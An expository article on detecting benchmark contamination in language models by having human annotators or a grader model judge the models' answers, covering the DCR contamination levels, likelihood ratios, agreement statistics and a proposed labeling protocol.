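# Using language models to grade answers for signs of benchmark contamination: accuracy and cost against human annotators

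## Benchmark contamination and the grader's task

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do and to rank them. MMLU, for example, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems. The usual score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. This score is evidence of problem-solving ability only if the model did not train on the same material, as Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri pointed out in *LogProber* (2024).

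Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items, its answers or information about the benchmark. One way to look for it is to ask the model about the benchmark and judge from each answer whether the model was trained on this material. People have usually judged the answers by hand, but a second language model, the grader, can do it instead. Using a grader saves labor, but we also need to know how often its verdicts agree with those of trained annotators and how much it costs.

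### How test material enters training, and what it does to scores

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) list four routes to contamination. Web crawlers pick up the repository that holds the benchmark's files. They also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that reproduce the problems. Developers fine-tune models on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark. Some practitioners deliberately add test items to the training data to rank higher on a leaderboard.

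Contamination also happens by accident to teams that filter their data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. The researchers also found differently worded equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the programming problems in CodeForces.

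*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell them apart from the mark alone. It is also hard to measure how much contamination raises a score, because most real models have no uncontaminated version to compare with. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created both versions. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on an arbitrary private fact that no model could work out. He then trained two versions of each model, so that for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a baseline near the 25% expected from guessing.

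In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies and jumped at around a hundred. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Singh's gains survived rewording. The two results are probably compatible, because Singh's models only had to link a key to a value, and rewording the task leaves that link intact, whereas the models trained on MATH had to reproduce entire solutions.

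Exposure to benchmark material does not necessarily raise a model's score. When Yax and colleagues trained a model on test questions without their answers, its familiarity with the questions was easy to detect, but its accuracy did not rise. A finding of contamination is therefore a reason to question a score, but it does not show how much the score is inflated, if at all.

### Four levels of contamination

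Definitions of contamination differ in breadth. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) includes any leakage that gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test example. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, sorts exposure into four levels of increasing severity. In *DCR* (Data Contamination Risk), Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) base a checking procedure on those levels.

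- Semantic level (L1): the student has seen the exam questions in different wording. The model has met text whose content is equivalent or closely related to the benchmark's. If a test item names Donald Trump as the 47th US president, a training sentence about Kamala Harris losing the 2024 election carries much the same knowledge.
- Information level (L2): the student has hints about the exam, such as that most multiple-choice answers are C, or that the questions come from chapter 3. The model has met descriptions of the benchmark, its metadata or the distribution of its labels. A model that has read that 70% of the items in a sentiment dataset are neutral may lean towards "neutral" when in doubt.
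- Data level (L3): the student has the actual questions. The model has met test items without their labels.
- Label level (L4): the student has the questions and the correct answers, and so does the model.

Xu and colleagues also write the levels as conditions. Training text counts at a given level when its similarity to the benchmark, or to information about the benchmark, reaches a threshold, and at L4 the labels must match as well. They give no values for the thresholds, so in practice the levels only guide a person's judgment. Their definitions put a benchmark's training split (the portion published for models to learn from) at L2, but in their experiments they used it as L3 material and the test split as L4. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about an answer's level.

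All four levels concern contamination during training. Angulo and colleagues add a kind that occurs during the test, for instance when a model finds the answers through web search. The evidence for this kind is in the record of the run, so questioning the model afterwards is the wrong way to detect it.

### From answers to a contamination score

The checking procedure starts with test questions, which an examiner writes separately for each level and puts to the inspected model, the one under suspicion. Somebody then reads each question together with its answer and decides, yes or no, whether the answer shows signs of exposure. The contamination score for level *i* is the average of those verdicts:

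$$S_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \mathrm{Check}(\text{question}_{i,k},\ \text{answer}_{i,k})$$

Here N_i is the number of test questions at level i, and Check equals 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Xu and colleagues used 20 questions per level. If 14 of the 20 answers at L1 get a "yes", the score S_1 is 0.70.

The grader performs the Check step in the formula, and the rest is counting. Xu and colleagues have a person do the check by default, but in an appendix they gave 3,600 answers to two OpenAI models, whose verdicts matched the human ones 68% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

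The grader sees a question and an answer but not the training data, so it can only judge whether the answer shows signs of contamination. A model may have seen a test item in training and still give an answer with no trace of it, and a model that never saw the item may guess the right detail. When researchers score a grader, they count an answer as "truly contaminated" if a trained annotator labeled it contaminated. That label can also be wrong about what happened in training.

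The DCR procedure uses a set of fuzzy-logic rules to combine the four scores into a single factor between 0 and 1 (a high score at L4, for example, means severe risk). The examiner then multiplies the model's accuracy by one minus that factor. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, this reduced accuracy on the movie-review benchmark SST-2 from 94.6% to 30.7%. SST-2 has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. The adjusted figure is best read as a penalty, and Xu and colleagues warn against taking it as the model's true performance. Some verdicts also affect the factor less than others. In one case, Xu and colleagues forced the L3 score from 0.50 to zero, and the factor moved only from 0.4913 to 0.4907. They present this as robustness, but it also means that ten wrong verdicts out of twenty would have barely changed the final number in that case. Assessing how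 well a grader works therefore requires looking at the verdicts themselves.

### Other ways to look for contamination

An auditor who has the training data can search it for test items, usually by matching runs of words. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters and standard baselines on reworded duplicates they had already confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

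A second family of methods uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Text from its training data tends to get high probabilities, but so does anything predictable, such as the next digit in 178178178. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical methods of this kind on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 tests.

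The auditor can also reword the benchmark and see whether the score falls. Reddy and Karmakar found that scores fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models when MMLU questions referred to their subjects indirectly (their breakdown by subject averages 11.5). A steady score doesn't rule out contamination, since Singh's result shows that the benefit of exposure can persist after rewording.

The first two approaches need access that outsiders seldom have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found companies most opaque about their training data and computing resources, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Many developers release a model's weights but withhold its training text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that the interfaces to the leading commercial models expose few or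 no probabilities.

The main appeal of answer-based checking is that anyone who can use a model can ask it questions and read its answers. Readers can also see the reason for a verdict, such as when an annotator says "yes" because a model recited the sizes of a benchmark's training and test splits. Lau and colleagues use another method that works from text alone. They ask a model for single next tokens, with and without related passages before them. On 11 open models, this separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets almost as well as the best probability-based method they compared. But they call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory, and their method produces a number for a whole dataset, with no answer for a person to inspect.

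Answer-based checking is weakest when it finds no signs of contamination. An answer may show no signs of exposure because the model never saw the benchmark or because the question was badly chosen. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination, and there is no reason to think answer-based checking is an exception.

### Measuring agreement with the annotators

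Suppose an annotator and a grader have both judged the same 100 answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Grader: contaminated | Grader: clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human label: contaminated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human label: clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the grader matches the human label, here 88% (16 contaminated and 72 clean answers out of 100). The base rate is the share of contaminated answers in the set, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated answers that the grader flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%.

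Accuracy alone can overstate how well a grader detects contamination. A grader that answered "clean" every time would be 80% accurate on this set, with a sensitivity of zero. The grader in the table is 88% accurate, but it is wrong in 8 of the 24 cases where it reports contamination. If all 100 answers belonged to one level, the contamination score would be 0.24 instead of 0.20.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The annotator calls 20% of the answers contaminated and the grader 24%. Two judges who handed out verdicts at random at those rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

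$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.656}{1 - 0.656} \approx 0.65$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The grader that always answers "clean" gets exactly 0.

Sensitivity can vary a good deal within one task, and a single overall accuracy figure can hide this. Spiesberger and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge whether a training text duplicated a test item, and compared its verdicts with their own labels on 190 pairs. The model recognized at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but it missed 30.4% of the less obvious CodeForces pairs, in which one problem was a subset of the other. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, a specificity of at least 94.5%.

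Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate. If the invented grader's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%, but only 5% of the answers are contaminated, accuracy rises slightly to 89.5%, while kappa drops to 0.39 and about seven in ten of the grader's flags are false. A rise in kappa can mislead just as easily. Angulo and colleagues had two people code what documents disclosed about contamination and related matters, and the median kappa for a single variable was 0.21. Pooling all the variables raised kappa to 0.46 by changing the correction for chance, although the coders agreed no better than before.

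## Choosing questions whose answers can reveal exposure

An answer is evidence of exposure only if a model that had not been exposed to the benchmark would be unlikely to give it. A model that recites a long test item word for word has almost certainly been exposed to it, but a model that knows who was President in 2018 could have learned that from news articles. The choice of questions therefore determines much of the result before any answers are graded.

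### How much one answer can prove

The strength of an answer as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answer is from an exposed model and from an unexposed one:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{exposed})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{not exposed})}$$

We multiply the odds of exposure before seeing the answer by this ratio to get the odds after seeing it. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25.

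Suppose, as an invented example, that an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a model was exposed to a dataset, and asks it for the sizes of the dataset's splits. An exposed model would answer correctly 60% of the time, and an unexposed model 1% of the time. A correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60, which raises the odds of exposure from 0.25 to 15 and the probability from 20% to about 94%. If the examiner instead asks about a famous fact that any model gets right 99% of the time, exposed or not, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

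The result depends heavily on how often unexposed models guess correctly. If they could guess the splits 10% of the time, the ratio would fall to 6, and the same correct answer would raise the probability of exposure only to 60%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used this ratio in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* to test whether a given example was in a model's training data. They argued that such tests should be judged by how many true cases they find while wrongly flagging at most about one example in a thousand. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. The same strictness makes sense when testing for benchmark contamination, since a false positive amounts to a false accusation against a developer.

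### The DCR test sheet

Xu and colleagues call their list of questions a test sheet. Ideally the benchmark's creators would write it, but an examiner can also draw one up later from the benchmark's topic and structure. The team chose 20 questions per level to balance labor against error. In a trial on one model, the average error of the adjusted accuracy fell from 12.48 points with five questions to 3.86 with 20, and only slightly further, to 3.61, with 50.

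The main example is LIAR2, a 2024 dataset of about 23,000 short political statements. Each statement has one of six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true".

| Level | What the examiner asks | Answer that counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | What makes fake-news detection difficult? Was or is Trump the President? | Shows familiarity with the subject |
| Information (L2) | How large are LIAR2's training, validation and test splits? | Correct or approximately correct |
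| Data and label (L3, L4) | Complete this half of an entry. Is this statement in LIAR2? Write a fake statement in LIAR2's format. | Comes close to the real data |

Xu and colleagues also consider it a strong sign of contamination if a model correctly calls an obscure LIAR2 claim false. This case fits L4 best. They give a single list of questions for L3 and L4, so the examiner has to decide which answers suggest exposure to the labels and which suggest exposure only to the statements.

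Asking for the sizes of a dataset's splits is a good question if the examiner marks it strictly. LIAR2 has roughly 18,400 training statements, 2,300 for validation and 2,300 for testing. This 80/10/10 split is one of the most common, so a model that had not been trained on any text about LIAR2 could guess the proportions. An examiner who accepts "approximately correct" answers should still require approximate counts, because a model is much less likely to guess 18,400 by luck.

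Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often asking a model to complete a partial benchmark entry gives misleading results. Seven open-weight models were shown the opening of 60 recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had to continue each one. Half of the problems were newer than every model. When the models saw 60% of a problem or less, none of them reproduced the rest exactly. When they saw 80%, 8.6% of attempts matched exactly, since often only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. A looser criterion, which accepted any continuation that overlapped heavily with the original, produced false positives in 2.1% of attempts at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

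The DCR sheet also accepts answers that are only close to the real entry, so its error rate is probably nearer to that of the looser criterion. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to fill in, and half of a short political statement may be shorter than that. Some text is predictable at any length. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the example of a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, which a model can continue from the first two names.

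An examiner can estimate how guessable an entry is by giving the same opening to unrelated models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems selected from MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met the looser criterion on 22.6%. Anand then counted only those on which models from other families typically did badly, which lowered the figure to 11.4%. For a newer Qwen model, the same step lowered it from 9.4% to 1.4%. This method can hide real contamination if the other models were also trained on the benchmark.

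**Recognizing an entry.** "Is this statement in LIAR2?" is a weak question by itself because some models tend to say yes. The examiner would also have to ask about statements from outside LIAR2 and compare how often the model says yes to each group. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) offers a better test, which shows the model an original entry, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these". Golchin and Surdeanu first run the quiz without any originals to see which positions the model favors. On one news dataset, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times out of 100 and "none" the other 71 times, so it would sometimes have picked an original placed at A even without having seen it in training. They therefore put the originals in positions that the model seldom picks.

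To test the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 entries from each of two datasets. The models picked out 70% to 87% of the entries they had trained on and 2% to 5% of entries they had not trained on. Dividing these rates gives likelihood ratios between 14 and about 43. Entries that appeared only once, early in a long training run, would probably give lower ratios.

A correct verdict on an obscure claim is weaker evidence of contamination than Xu and colleagues suggest. In their results, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right LIAR2 label for 24.4% of the test statements before they trained it on the test set, and for 45.7% afterwards. A correct label therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which would raise a 20% probability of contamination to 32%. A correct answer to a true-or-false question is weaker still, since a model can guess right half the time. The verdict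 would be stronger evidence if the model also supplied a detail found in few texts besides the benchmark.

**Imitating the format.** A made-up political statement in roughly the right style shows very little, unless it turns out to be a real entry.

### The dispute over semantic-level questions

Since the contamination score is a plain average, easy questions can produce a high score without any evidence of exposure. This is the main objection to L1. Practically every language model can answer that Trump was President, whether or not it trained on LIAR2, so the likelihood ratio is 1. L1 also conflicts with the test sheet's general rule that a contaminated answer should reflect knowledge "not typically derivable from general knowledge".

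L1 is defined to include exposure to content closely related to the benchmark, so detecting it does not require showing that a model saw the benchmark itself. A model that knows about Trump has read plenty of material related to LIAR2, a dataset of political claims. Such reading can also raise scores. In the L1 experiments, models were trained on news articles and on fake-news research that did not cite LIAR2 or its predecessor LIAR. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on LIAR2 rose from 16.3% to 28.8%, although the same kind of background reading made almost no difference on GSM8K.

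This suggests that L1 measures something, but that may not be contamination. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, the survey that the four levels come from, describes the semantic level as exposure to identical or derivative content of the benchmark. That includes a reworded test item but not a newspaper report on an election. Under the broader DCR definition, any model trained on news is exposed to LIAR2, so there are no unexposed models for comparison. It is also unclear why a fake-news benchmark should penalize knowledge of politics, since the task requires it.

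The choice of definition affects the final result, because under the DCR rules a high L1 score is enough for a rating of "significant" risk. The Qwen2.5 models' knowledge cutoff is October 2023, before LIAR2 came out. Before any deliberate contamination, the smallest model had a DCR factor of 0 on LIAR2, and the 7B model had a factor of 57%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger models had been trained on related news, material on fake-news detection or the older LIAR data. That is possible, especially since LIAR2's statements date from 2007 to 2023 and many must have appeared elsewhere. But larger models also have more general knowledge of politics, and the combined factor can't be used to separate the two explanations. In a GSM8K case where the researchers had deliberately added L3 material, the L1 score was 0.70 and the L3 score only 0.50.

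L1 scores are more useful when reported separately, as a measure of how familiar a model is with the topic. To find evidence of semantic exposure in the narrower sense, an examiner could reword a particular test item and ask for a detail that is hard to find outside the benchmark and its derivatives.

### Exposed models whose answers show nothing

The opposite error is to miss real exposure. In the invented example, an exposed model fails the splits question 40% of the time and an unexposed model 99% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the probability of exposure from 20% to about 9%. This is useful evidence, but far from enough to rule out exposure, and for many real questions, a failure is even weaker evidence.

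Some models refuse to reproduce text from a dataset. When Golchin and Surdeanu asked two versions of GPT-4 to complete dataset entries, the June 2023 version could recite an entry exactly, but the November 2023 version often declined. The researchers attribute the refusals to new filters against reproducing copyrighted text. Both versions still picked the original entry in a quiz question, which requires only a single letter as an answer.

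Other models answer that they have not seen the data, but this is poor evidence because a model may have been trained on the statements without learning which dataset they belong to. The DCR experiments probably understate this problem. Xu and colleagues began their L3 and L4 training texts with a line that named the benchmark, which gave their models a much better chance of connecting the entries with the name than a model trained on the same claims from a news site would have.

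Most often the model cannot recall the text. When Golchin and Surdeanu asked their deliberately contaminated models to complete entries, they detected at most 1% of the entries, compared with 70% to 87% in the quiz. If exposed models succeed only 1% of the time, a failed completion lowers a 20% probability of exposure only to 19.8%. Lau and colleagues found a similar weakness in 11 models with known training data. They gave each model 50 tokens of a document and measured how much of the next 50 it reproduced. This separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the modest result to models seeing most ordinary text only about once in training, too rarely to memorize it.

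Later training can also remove the signs of exposure. Anand examined two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math. Earlier researchers had found that the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of the text. The model fine-tuned from it completed 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the exposure, but Anand treats this as a likely explanation rather than a proven one.

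Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested the effect under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers, and kept the other half for comparison. This raised its average score 8.8 points above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. They then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions to clean problems.

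After reinforcement learning, the contamination was harder to detect. The AUC of a detector based on the probabilities of the model's responses fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and longer training pushed it close to chance. But the contaminated model kept most of its advantage, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks against 40.5% for a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. The researchers traced the drop in detection to clipping, a common way to limit how far each training step can move the model. When they removed clipping, the detector's performance fell much less.

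Their results for methods that use only the model's text are more relevant to an answer-based check. Asking the model to complete a question had an AUC of just 0.53 before any reinforcement learning, and 0.56 on a Llama model. Wang and colleagues had to show the models 80% of each question, because with less text the models started solving the problem instead of completing it. But Anand found exact matches by luck at that length, so it may be hard to find any length that works for reasoning models.

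In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models that could already reason well by training them, as a last stage, on benchmark questions with full chains of reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detector stayed near chance. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, which suggests that they had learned how to solve this type of problem rather than memorized particular solutions. Wang and colleagues did not try questions about splits or labels, but these would probably reveal little here, because training on problems and solutions need not teach a model anything about the dataset they came from.

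### Limits on any judge

If exposed and unexposed models give the same answers, nobody can tell them apart by reading those answers. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, put this in mathematical form and also estimated how many benchmark items an audit needs when the answers differ only somewhat. To detect contamination 80% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of clean cases, the number is roughly

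$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e is the gap between the average results on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on unseen items.

Under this formula, the number of items an audit needs depends heavily on the question used. Suppose a model has seen a tenth of a benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B's results on LIAR2 labels, e is about 0.5 and the audit needs about 2,500 items, more than LIAR2's whole test split. With GPT-3.5's best quiz results, e is about 4.9 and 25 items are enough. These figures are rough, since Shihab and colleagues found the approximation unreliable when it called for small samples. Even so, the label question needs about a hundred times as many items, and grading its answers more carefully could not make up that difference.

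The other limit is that examiners seldom know how an unexposed version of the model would have answered. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders cannot establish this for a large commercial model, because they cannot retrain it without the disputed data. Examiners often test the model on newer material instead, but newer text differs in other ways, such as the events it describes.

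Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a model reciting a long passage that it could hardly produce by chance. Another requires the publisher to add a random string to the data before release. If the publisher drew the string from 1,000 candidates, a model that never saw it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark creators hold back a random selection of items, which would show how a model responds to comparable questions it has not seen. The widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no such set.

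A grader can also misread answers, but correcting those mistakes would not remove these limits. Even if an annotator and a grader agree that the answer about Trump shows contamination, that answer is not evidence that the model was exposed to LIAR2.

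## Collecting human labels as the standard of comparison

The value of comparing a grader with human annotators depends on who the annotators are, what they know about the inspected models and how often they agree with each other.

### The annotators in the DCR study

Xu and colleagues labeled the answers in the DCR study themselves. They describe themselves as PhD-level computer science researchers in English-speaking countries. The yes-or-no format lets a tester record verdicts quickly while running the questions.

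The 3,600 answers in Xu and colleagues' grader comparison come from the LIAR2 experiments. They used nine models, each in five variants: the original and four copies that they had trained further on L1, L2, L3 or L4 material. Each of the 45 variants answered 80 questions three times, and for each question the comparison used only the attempt of the "best quality", a term they don't define. If they preferred the most specific answers, they probably also favored answers that show signs of exposure, so the set may contain more of these than an examiner would normally see.

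Xu and colleagues do not say how many people judged each answer or how often two of them agreed. Without the agreement rate, it is hard to assess a grader that matches, say, 85% of the labels. The grader may be making mistakes, or it may differ from the annotators about as often as they differ from each other. The paper also doesn't mention hiding which model variant gave each answer. A tester who records verdicts while running the questions would normally know the variant, and someone who knows that a model has trained on the test set may read a vague answer as a sign of exposure.

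### How often annotators agree

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) does report agreement between annotators, though for a different task. The paper presents a toolkit that checks multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws and counts an item as contaminated if it appears online. To test the toolkit, an annotator searched for 229 items on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and answered "yes" if any web page contained the exact item. A second annotator relabeled 50 random items and agreed on 84% of them. Agreement was also above 80% for each of two other kinds of flaw, tested the same way.

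With only fifty items, an observed agreement of 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. Balepur and colleagues don't report kappa for the two annotators, but about 54% of the items were contaminated according to the human labels. If both annotators said "yes" at that rate, they would agree by chance half the time, and kappa would be about 0.68.

The two annotators disagreed on whether 8 of the 50 items were online, even though an annotator can settle that question by producing the web page. One of them may have found pages that the other missed. Annotators who look for signs of exposure in a model's answer often have no evidence that definite, so they could easily disagree more.

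How well annotators agree depends heavily on what they compare the answer with. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu had two experts decide whether a model's completion exactly or nearly matched the real dataset entry. The experts agreed almost perfectly, which Golchin and Surdeanu attribute to the small sample and to contamination being evident when it occurs. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison, in which models wrote published scientific formulas from memory and five researchers judged whether 135 of these attempts had the same mathematical form as the originals. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.76.

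Agreement was lower in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them. Two experts independently classified the outcome for the disputed claim in 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.54. A language model given the same instructions reached 0.52 against the human labels. The categories themselves seem hard to apply, which a better grader would not fix.

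Annotators can also agree less when they have more labels to choose from. Three annotators for *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal-memory assistants, had a kappa of 0.65 when they marked answers correct or incorrect, and 0.42 on a task with five labels. The two tasks differed in other ways too, but the result is a reason to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each contamination level instead of asking annotators to pick a level.

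Balepur and colleagues used researchers as annotators because an earlier study of question quality had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts 25% of the time. But *Assessing Educational Quality* (Moore, Bier and Stamper, 2024) compared 84 crowdworkers with three language models on judging educational content, and the workers from one platform, Prolific, gave the best assessments. Neither study concerned contamination. Crowdworkers could probably compare a completion with a real entry, but judging whether a detail about LIAR2 is obscure takes some knowledge of the field.

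### Time and the number of test questions

Xu and colleagues estimate that a tester who knows the subject needs about five minutes per test question. This includes drafting the question, asking the original model and its four contaminated variants three times each, and recording the results. If the estimate applies to each level separately, a full sheet of 80 questions takes 6 hours and 40 minutes for one model and its variants.

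A grader saves only part of this time, since people still have to draft the questions and run them. Judging can be quick when there is a reference answer. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each spent about six hours judging whether answers were correct. They made a total of 10,800 judgments, at roughly six seconds per judgment. Checking for signs of exposure is probably slower, especially if the annotator has to look up details of the dataset.

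In the trial that led Xu and colleagues to use 20 questions per level, they varied the number for Qwen2.5-7B on LIAR2.

| Questions per level | Average error (points) | Estimated time (minutes) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 12.48 | 25 |
| 10 | 5.21 | 50 |
| 20 | 3.86 | 100 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 150 |
| 40 | 3.78 | 200 |
| 50 | 3.61 | 250 |

Going from 20 to 50 would take another 150 minutes and reduce the error by only 0.25 points.

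However, "error" here means the average gap between the adjusted accuracy of the contaminated variants and that of the original model, not the share of wrong verdicts. This gap can be small even if the annotators detect none of the added contamination. If they had given the four variants the same verdicts as the original, the DCR factor would have stayed at 57%. The variants' raw accuracy was on average 9.1 points above the original's, so the average error would have been 9.1 × (1 − 0.57), or about 3.9 points, practically the same as the reported 3.86. If the annotators had called every answer contaminated, the factor under the published rules would have been about 80%, and the error would have fallen to about 1.9 points.

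The experiment therefore suggests that results stabilize at around 20 questions, but it doesn't show that 20 questions produce accurate labels. A score based on 20 answers is also imprecise. If 14 of the 20 answers are "yes", the score is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.85 if we treat the questions as a random sample of those the examiner could have asked. With 35 out of 50, the interval would be 0.56 to 0.81.

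### Human labels and true exposure

The main weakness of human labels is that they are opinions about exposure. In the DCR experiments, Xu and colleagues also had a factual record, because they had added the contamination themselves. They call this record "gold labels" and explain that they did not tune their fuzzy-logic rules to it because a real-world examiner would not have it. Yet they used their own verdicts, rather than this record, to score the graders.

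A grader's accuracy against human labels can differ from its accuracy against true exposure. Suppose that 100 answers come from a model that trained on the test set and 100 from an identical model that did not. A careful annotator finds signs of exposure in 30 answers from the first model and, because of lucky guesses, in 5 from the second. A grader that gave the same 200 verdicts would be 100% accurate against the human labels. Its accuracy against true exposure would be 62.5%, with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%.

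Agreement with human labels is the right measure for an examiner who already trusts the manual check and wants to save labor. An examiner who wants to know whether a "yes" means the model was trained on the benchmark needs to compare the verdicts with the model's actual training exposure.

Xu and colleagues could have made both comparisons. At each level, they put 20 questions to nine variants trained on that level's material and to the nine original models, which gave 180 answers from each group. They could have reported how often the annotators and the graders said "yes" for each group. The original Qwen models are an uncertain reference because nobody outside Alibaba knows what they were trained on. The two InstructLM models are a better reference because their developers trained them from scratch on RefinedWeb, a published web corpus, but they account for only 40 of the 180 original-model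 answers per level. The analysis would also need a rule for overlapping levels, since a variant trained on test items with their labels counts as exposed at both L3 and L4 because its training material includes the items themselves.

The DCR factors roughly indicate how well the human labels tracked the added contamination. Training on L4 material raised the LIAR2 factor for eight of the nine models, by between 0.6 and 35 points. Qwen2.5-7B's factor fell from 57.0% to 56.5%, even though the model had just trained on the test set with its answers and its accuracy had nearly doubled. Xu and colleagues suggest that its initial contamination was so high that the added test data made little difference, but that does not explain why the factor reached 64.7% after training on L1 material. Because the factor is a coarse summary, the individual verdicts may have been more accurate than it suggests,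 but the published figures provide little evidence of that.

There is some direct evidence that people can recognize contamination in a model known to have it. *Time Travel in LLMs* reports training GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that its human evaluators had judged uncontaminated. Afterwards, the evaluators found at least one exact copy of a training entry in its output for every dataset. The test was easy because both the training text and the questions named each dataset and split. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all three datasets were contaminated by then.

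Balepur and colleagues label each item by whether it was available on the web for developers to collect. They assume that an item found online is probably in the training data of at least one model. This label is the same for every model, so it cannot be the standard for judging one model's answers.

### A workable protocol

Annotators need written criteria for each level before they start. For LIAR2, these could be stricter than the DCR rules, to exclude answers that an unexposed model might well give:

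| Level | Say "yes" if the answer | Example of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | Gives a detail from a reworded test item that is hard to find elsewhere | Knows that Trump was President |
| Information (L2) | Gives roughly correct counts for the splits | Says only that the split is 80/10/10 |
| Data (L3) | Restores at least 15 missing words of an entry almost exactly | Continues the entry plausibly in other words |
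| Label (L4) | Gives the correct label and a further detail specific to the benchmark | Gives only the correct label |

Each criterion should come with several real answers as examples, including borderline ones. The annotators can try the criteria on a small practice set, and the examiner can rewrite any that annotators apply differently from one another. The final comparison should exclude the practice answers.

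At least two people should label every answer independently, and three are better because a majority settles any yes-or-no disagreement. They should not know which model or variant gave an answer, or how the grader labeled it. Huang and colleagues hid both and shuffled the order. The annotator for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent facts about users, worked under the same conditions and saw only the information that the grader had. In contamination grading, if the annotators can look up the real LIAR2 entry and the grader cannot, a disagreement may reflect the grader's missing information rather than poor reading.

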